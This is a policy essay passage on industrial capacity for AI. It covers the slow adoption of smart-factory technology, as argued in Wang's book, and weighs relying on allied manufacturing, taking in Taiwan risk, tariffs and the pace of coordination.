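Even a factory with enough workers and power may take years to adopt existing technology. About a decade ago, consultants predicted a revolution in "smart factories", in which sensors and software would connect machines and improve production. McKinsey forecast in 2015 that this technology would create $1.2 trillion to $3.7 trillion of value a year in factories by 2025. The research firm IDC forecast in 2017 that manufacturers would spend $102 billion on it.

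Wang's *Manufacturing's Missing Revolution* argues that the manufacturing revolution mostly didn't happen. General Electric and Siemens both built software platforms for factories and later scaled back their ambitions. By Wang's account, only one US-listed company dealt solely in this technology, with revenue of $1.4 billion. US manufacturing productivity was flat between 2007 and 2022.

Wang concludes that the forecasts were wrong by orders of magnitude. That may overstate the failure, because large companies such as Siemens and Amazon also sell these products, and their sales are harder to separate out. McKinsey made a milder admission in 2021, saying that results were generally at the low end of its range and that many manufacturers were stuck in the pilot phase.

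Wang, who spent a decade working on strategy for technology companies, illustrates the problem with predictive maintenance, which uses sensors and software to predict when a machine will break so that it can be repaired first. A factory owner needs sensors, a wireless network, networking equipment, cybersecurity, cloud computing and algorithms, as well as someone to make them work together. Most come from different vendors, and none is much use without the others. In 2024 only 2 percent of US manufacturers had adopted 5G networks.

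The software also needs records of past breakdowns, but many factories keep these on paper or not at all. If the software predicts a breakdown that wasn't going to happen, the owner pays for an unnecessary repair. So a manufacturer typically tries the software on one set of machines for a year or two. Each additional factory then decides separately whether to adopt it, using its own budget.

Small companies have the hardest time modernizing. According to Tobin, 98 percent of US manufacturers are small or medium-sized, many struggle to finance upgrades, and only 12 percent of American factories use advanced robotics. Using Census Bureau surveys of US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that companies adopting AI initially lost 1.3 percentage points of productivity on average, although some later grew faster than their competitors.

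China tried to solve the coordination problem directly. In 2017 its State Council called for about ten broad industrial software platforms, 300,000 specialized applications and a common system for identifying every machine and part. Provinces then set their own targets and offered funding. Wang thinks China moved ahead for this reason and wants the United States to help companies buy and use such technology. But the plan's targets don't show what factories achieved, and in 2022 most Chinese manufacturers still lacked even basic digitalization.

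AI itself could remove some of these obstacles. An AI system that writes software well can connect incompatible machines or turn paper records into usable data, which would reduce the need for expensive specialists. Installing sensors and testing the system on a working production line would still take time. The record of smart factories is a reason to expect that, once an AI system can run a factory, it will take years for thousands of factories to use one, unless owners build new plants around it.

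### Relying on allies' factories

A rival policy starts from the view that the United States is too small to match China's industry alone. Kurt Campbell, Biden's deputy secretary of state, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at Biden's National Security Council, argued for it in *Underestimating China*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article. Under their goal of "allied scale," the United States and its partners would combine their factories, markets and technology until they outweighed China.

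Whether the partners already do so depends on who belongs and what one counts.

| Measure of world manufacturing | China | United States and partners | Countries included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output, 2020 | 35% | 22% | United States, Japan, Germany |
| Value added, recent | About 28% | About 37% | United States, eurozone, Japan |
| Campbell and Doshi's estimate | About a third | About half | United States, EU, Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico and others |

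Campbell and Doshi's total is the most favorable because it covers the most countries. Some of those countries, such as India, are not treaty allies and might stay neutral in a conflict.

For AI, what the allies make matters more than their share of total output. South Korean companies produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Japanese and European companies supply many of the industrial robots, gas turbines and transformers that American buyers are waiting for. Most of the allies' weak points are also America's, particularly refined rare earths and magnets, although the Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium, a rare earth, in Malaysia in 2025.

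Besides additional imports, Campbell and Doshi want Japanese and South Korean companies to help rebuild American shipyards, Taiwanese companies to build fabs in the United States, and Washington to share more of its military technology. They also propose that the United States and its allies lower trade barriers among themselves and keep common barriers against subsidized Chinese goods.

Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced processors, and China could blockade or attack the island. Relying on allies would do little good if the most important supplier were the first to be cut off. Supporters of relying on allies usually propose spreading production among several countries. TSMC has opened a fab in Japan and is building one in Germany, but neither is for the most advanced processors. For those, extra capacity in Arizona is still better protection against losing supply from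 Taiwan.

Tariffs are a more immediate problem, because the administration has proposed new ones on most of the countries whose help it would need, and its metal tariffs already apply to many of their exports. Defenders of the tariffs point out that pressure has produced large pledges of investment in the United States, including $550 billion from Japan and $350 billion from South Korea in 2025. But pledges made under pressure may be slow to produce factories, and tariffs on allied machinery make those factories more expensive to equip.

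Coordination also takes time. The United States and the EU spent two years negotiating a joint policy on steel and aluminum and missed their own deadline in October 2023. A small group with a specific aim can move faster. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar limits about three months later. Agreements on particular goods, such as transformers or memory chips, therefore seem more realistic than a single trade bloc.

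Allied factories would have a great advantage in an AI takeoff lasting less than two years because they already exist. A plant in Japan or South Korea could ship memory or robots in the first month, while a new American plant might not open in time. But allies might want to keep those goods for themselves. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 Covid vaccine doses that Australia, a friendly country, had already ordered. Stockpiles on American soil and contracts that reserve part of a factory's output would reduce this risk, though a government that felt threatened could still stop exports.
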